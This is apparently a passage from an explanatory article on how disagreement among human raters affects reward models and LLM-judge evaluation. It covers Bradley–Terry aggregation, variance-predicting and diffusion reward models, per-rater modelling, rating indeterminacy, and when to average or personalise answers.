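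*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example with higher stakes. A company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' votes. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This greatly harms the students who need the grant, for little benefit to the majority.

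"Distributional Preference Learning" uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's vote but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income, profession or mood, or the instructions the rater followed. The paper proves that no method can always recover people's average satisfaction from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

Bradley–Terry instead ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. This result assumes unlimited data in which raters compare all pairs of answers equally often.

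*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows how this can reward an answer that nobody likes much. Three equally common types of reader judge summaries of different lengths. The first three rows of the table show how much each type values each summary, and the last row comes from the Bradley–Terry formula.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
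| Readers who want detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Readers who want brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Readers who slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Average chance of beating another summary | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the highest Borda count but the lowest average value. Although its lead is tiny, a language model trained to maximise reward would still favour it. The winner can also depend on which other answers were in the data. In another example, raising a third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

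Neither problem arises if the disagreement is ordinary noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry ranks answers by their average value if hidden influences affect each answer independently and with equal strength. Random slips could meet these conditions, but mistakes that are more common with long answers would not.

The average may not be the right target either. It counts one point of the doctor's satisfaction as equal to one point of the researcher's, an equality that is hard to check. It also gives more influence to people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

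### Reward models that predict disagreement

A team that has several votes per pair can train on all of them. If three out of five raters prefer A, the training target becomes 60% for A instead of 100%. But a standard reward model can only represent the split as a smaller gap between the two answers' scores, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. A small gap could mean that everyone finds the answers about equally good, or that people feel strongly in opposite directions.

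Zhang and colleagues, who had sorted disputes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by apparent cause, tested whether reward models could recognise contested pairs. They trained models on each collection and tested them on 500 other pairs from it. Standard models favoured one answer on contested pairs almost as decisively as on pairs where raters agreed. Training on every vote didn't fix this. In MultiPref, it made the model less confident in general without teaching it which pairs divided people. The average probability given to the favoured answer fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs, and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most raters called a tie.

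The team then trained models to predict a mean and a variance for each answer's reward, so each reward is a bell curve instead of a single number. Comparing two answers' curves gives the chance of each possible vote. A reward difference under 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training adjusts the curves so that the predicted shares of votes match the real ones.

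The team identified contested pairs by looking for answers with similar means and large variances. Standard models have no variance, so for them the team treated a small gap between the two answers' scores as the sign of a dispute. The detection score in the table is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing would score 0.5.

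| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Standard, every label | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier training method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new training method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
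| Predicted share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The new mean-and-variance model predicted raters' choices as accurately as the standard one, but it was weak at detecting contested pairs. If the detection scores for contested and agreed pairs both follow bell curves with the same spread, a team that wanted to catch half of the contested pairs in MultiPref would also flag about a third of the agreed ones.

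Some of the improvement may come from better use of the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues' earlier training method also predicts a variance, but it ignores ties and treats slight and strong preferences alike. It did much worse on both measures in MultiPref.

Fang and colleagues show that wins and losses alone can't determine the size of a variance, because multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten doesn't change the votes the model predicts. They solve this by also finding out whether each answer passes two quality thresholds, such as "acceptable" and "excellent".

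Suppose we place those thresholds at 0 and 1. If 84% of raters call an answer at least acceptable and 16% call it excellent, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.5. If 60% call another answer at least acceptable and 40% call it excellent, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 2 because raters are much more divided. Fang and colleagues report better results with this method on four preference datasets. However, they got their threshold labels from other reward models and LLM judges, so the variances partly depend on automatic scores.

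A bell curve also has only one peak. If half the readers score the long answer 7.8 and half score it 5.4, the curve will centre on 6.6, a score neither group gave. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) can predict several peaks. It starts from a random number and refines it step by step into a plausible reward for the answer, then repeats this many times to build a distribution. Its predictions had multiple peaks more often when human raters disagreed more.

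Two peaks in the scores don't prove that raters have different priorities. In the earlier example of a dangerous dose, missing the mistake raised the researcher's score for the long answer from 6.0 to 7.8. If half of a panel missed it, the scores would form two groups even if everyone had the same priorities. Similarly, a large variance could come from careless raters, a vague question or a real conflict over what an answer should do. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) estimates a scale for preferences but does not treat it as a measure of rating noise, because disagreement can be legitimate.

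A predicted spread can be useful even if we don't know its cause. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without labelling which was which. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A model that predicted a distribution of rewards did so 32% of the time when they used its average, but only 13% when they used the bottom 1% of the distribution. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness was still 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

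For long answers, a similar rule would favor those that few people strongly dislike. That could be a sensible default for medical questions, but it would also penalize good answers that some raters scored carelessly.

### Models of individual raters and groups

Another option is to predict how each rater would vote. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works on disagreement and sorts the methods into three families. The oldest includes the Dawid–Skene method. The second uses one network to read the text and a separate output layer for each rater to predict their label. The third represents each rater by a list of numbers, learned from their votes, and feeds it into a shared network along with the text. This approach works better when thousands of raters have cast only a few votes each.

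The most successful methods use partial pooling, which estimates each rater's preferences from both their own votes and those of other raters. Suppose raters choose the shorter answer half the time on average, but the doctor chose it in four pairs out of five, a rate of 80%. Partial pooling might add ten votes at the average rate, five of them for the shorter answer, which gives an estimate of (4 + 5) / (5 + 10), or 60%. If the doctor had chosen the shorter answer in 40 pairs out of 50, the estimate would be 75%. The average has less effect as a rater's votes accumulate, so the method treats a consistent preference as a firm priority only when there are enough votes to support it.

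Individual raters are harder to model on long answers because each person rates few of them. A model of one computer scientist in the study by Hwang and colleagues would have only 30 comparisons to learn from, so it would rely heavily on the group average. Much of the research that Xu and Jurgens review also concerns shorter and more subjective judgments, such as whether a comment is toxic, so its successes may not carry over to long answers.

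Modelling groups needs fewer votes from each person, but the groups have to be relevant. Xu and Jurgens report mixed evidence on whether age, gender and similar traits help predict ratings, and warn that models that use them can produce stereotypes. For a question about sleep apnoea, it is probably more useful to know whether the reader is a patient, a doctor or a researcher.

A model of a rater will reproduce that person's mistakes as well as their priorities. Xu and Jurgens acknowledge that recorded disagreement can mix differences of perspective with confusion and fatigue. Their review also finds that few methods model the wording of the task.

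### Judges tested against a single correct rating

Aggregation causes a related problem when teams test an LLM judge. They usually treat the majority rating as correct and count how often the judge matches it. Zhang and colleagues found that a commonly used judge picked a winner on 74% of contested pairs in MultiPref, about as often as on pairs where raters agreed (73%). Such a judge would be a poor way to test an assistant that asks for clarification when a question is vague. In one benchmark, they found six divisive questions where an assistant had asked for clarification, and the judge marked it down on five.

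Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study items for which more than one rating is acceptable. Suppose 100 raters judge whether an answer is complete. Thirty would accept only "yes", 30 would accept only "no", and 40 would accept either. If the form requires one response and those 40 choose "no", the majority label is "no" by 70 to 30. An LLM judge that says "yes" is then scored as wrong, although 70 raters would have accepted its response. If raters could mark every acceptable option, "yes" and "no" would each get 70 marks.

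In simulations, forced choices often distorted the choice of judge more than raters' mistakes did. Mistakes tend to hurt all judges equally, but forced choices hurt judges that settle unclear cases differently from people. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than correcting for either problem, but one rating was as good as three if the form had an option for unclear cases.

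The team then compared five judges on real online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The judge chosen by the usual methods performed 34% worse than the best one, measured by how often a judge would make the same decision as human raters about whether to remove a comment.

That figure depends on an assumption, because the raters had made forced choices and nobody knew which other labels they would have accepted. The team tried several assumptions. The 34% comes from assuming that 30% of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". In that case, the usual method selected a judge that matched people's decisions on 55% of comments, while the best judge matched them on 84%. When the assumed share was 20% or less, the usual method selected the best judge. At zero, a measure based on acceptable options selected a judge that matched only 6% of decisions,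 although another judge matched 61%.

The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine language models. It reports that the usual methods select judges that perform up to 31% worse than those selected using ratings in which raters mark every option they consider acceptable. This is stronger evidence that the problem is general, but 31% is the worst case, not the typical loss. The safest approach is to have at least some raters mark all the options they consider acceptable, so that nobody has to guess which ones they would
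 accept.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

No method of handling votes is right for every kind of disagreement:

| Why raters disagree | What would reveal it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary slips | Raters change their votes when asked again | Average more ratings |
| Mistakes that raters repeat | Raters change their votes after seeing what they missed | Check facts, or use raters who know more |
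| Different readings of the task | Agreement rises once the instructions or the asker's needs are clear | Rewrite the task and collect new ratings |
| No preference | Raters choose "no preference" if they can | Offer that option and don't force a winner |
| Stable priorities | Votes stay the same after all these checks, and predict the rater's choices on new pairs | Model the differences, or personalise answers |

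Saravanan and colleagues propose a simpler rule. If many raters have no preference, the team should ask further questions or decline to choose. Otherwise, the team should personalise if the disagreement lasts and average if it does not. Their simulations show that the rule works when the data include both repeat ratings and a "no preference" option and fails when either is missing.

The rule doesn't separate priorities from mistakes that raters repeat, or from lasting differences in how they read the task. An assistant personalised to someone who believes the wrong figure about sleep apnoea might keep repeating that figure. It therefore makes sense to correct factual errors and unclear instructions before modelling anyone's preferences.

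When raters disagree because their priorities differ in stable ways, averaging their labels as if the disagreement were noise could give the minority the wrong kind of answer every time. Asking readers what kind of answer they want might solve this more simply than modelling each rater.

### The case for one default answer

Even if all of the disagreement comes from stable priorities, someone may still have to choose one answer for everyone. A printed leaflet has only one text, and an assistant answering a stranger's first question knows little about who is asking. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy is necessary when a system can't tell users apart, and may be better when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. An answer should mention a dangerous side effect even if the doctor reading it dislikes long answers.

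Aggregation is then unavoidable, but majority voting is only one way to do it. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards gives an answer that doesn't depend on arbitrary features of how we measure those rewards. They recommend equal weights, which means maximising average satisfaction. A team can't work out this average from anonymous votes, so it needs to know something about who cast them. Even two votes from each person allow a partial correction.

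Shirali and colleagues show that even if every type of user has judged every pair of answers, methods that train a language model directly on preferences can reach the best single policy only by ignoring every pair on which the types disagree. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their rewards, which takes more resources.

The choice of default also depends on who will read the answers. With the scores from the earlier example, the long answer scores higher on average only if more than 62.5% of readers are like the researcher. A panel with 60% researchers would favor the short answer on average, but a website where 90% of readers are researchers should use the long one. A team could adjust for this difference if it had kept each rater's scores and profession, but not from the majority's choice alone.
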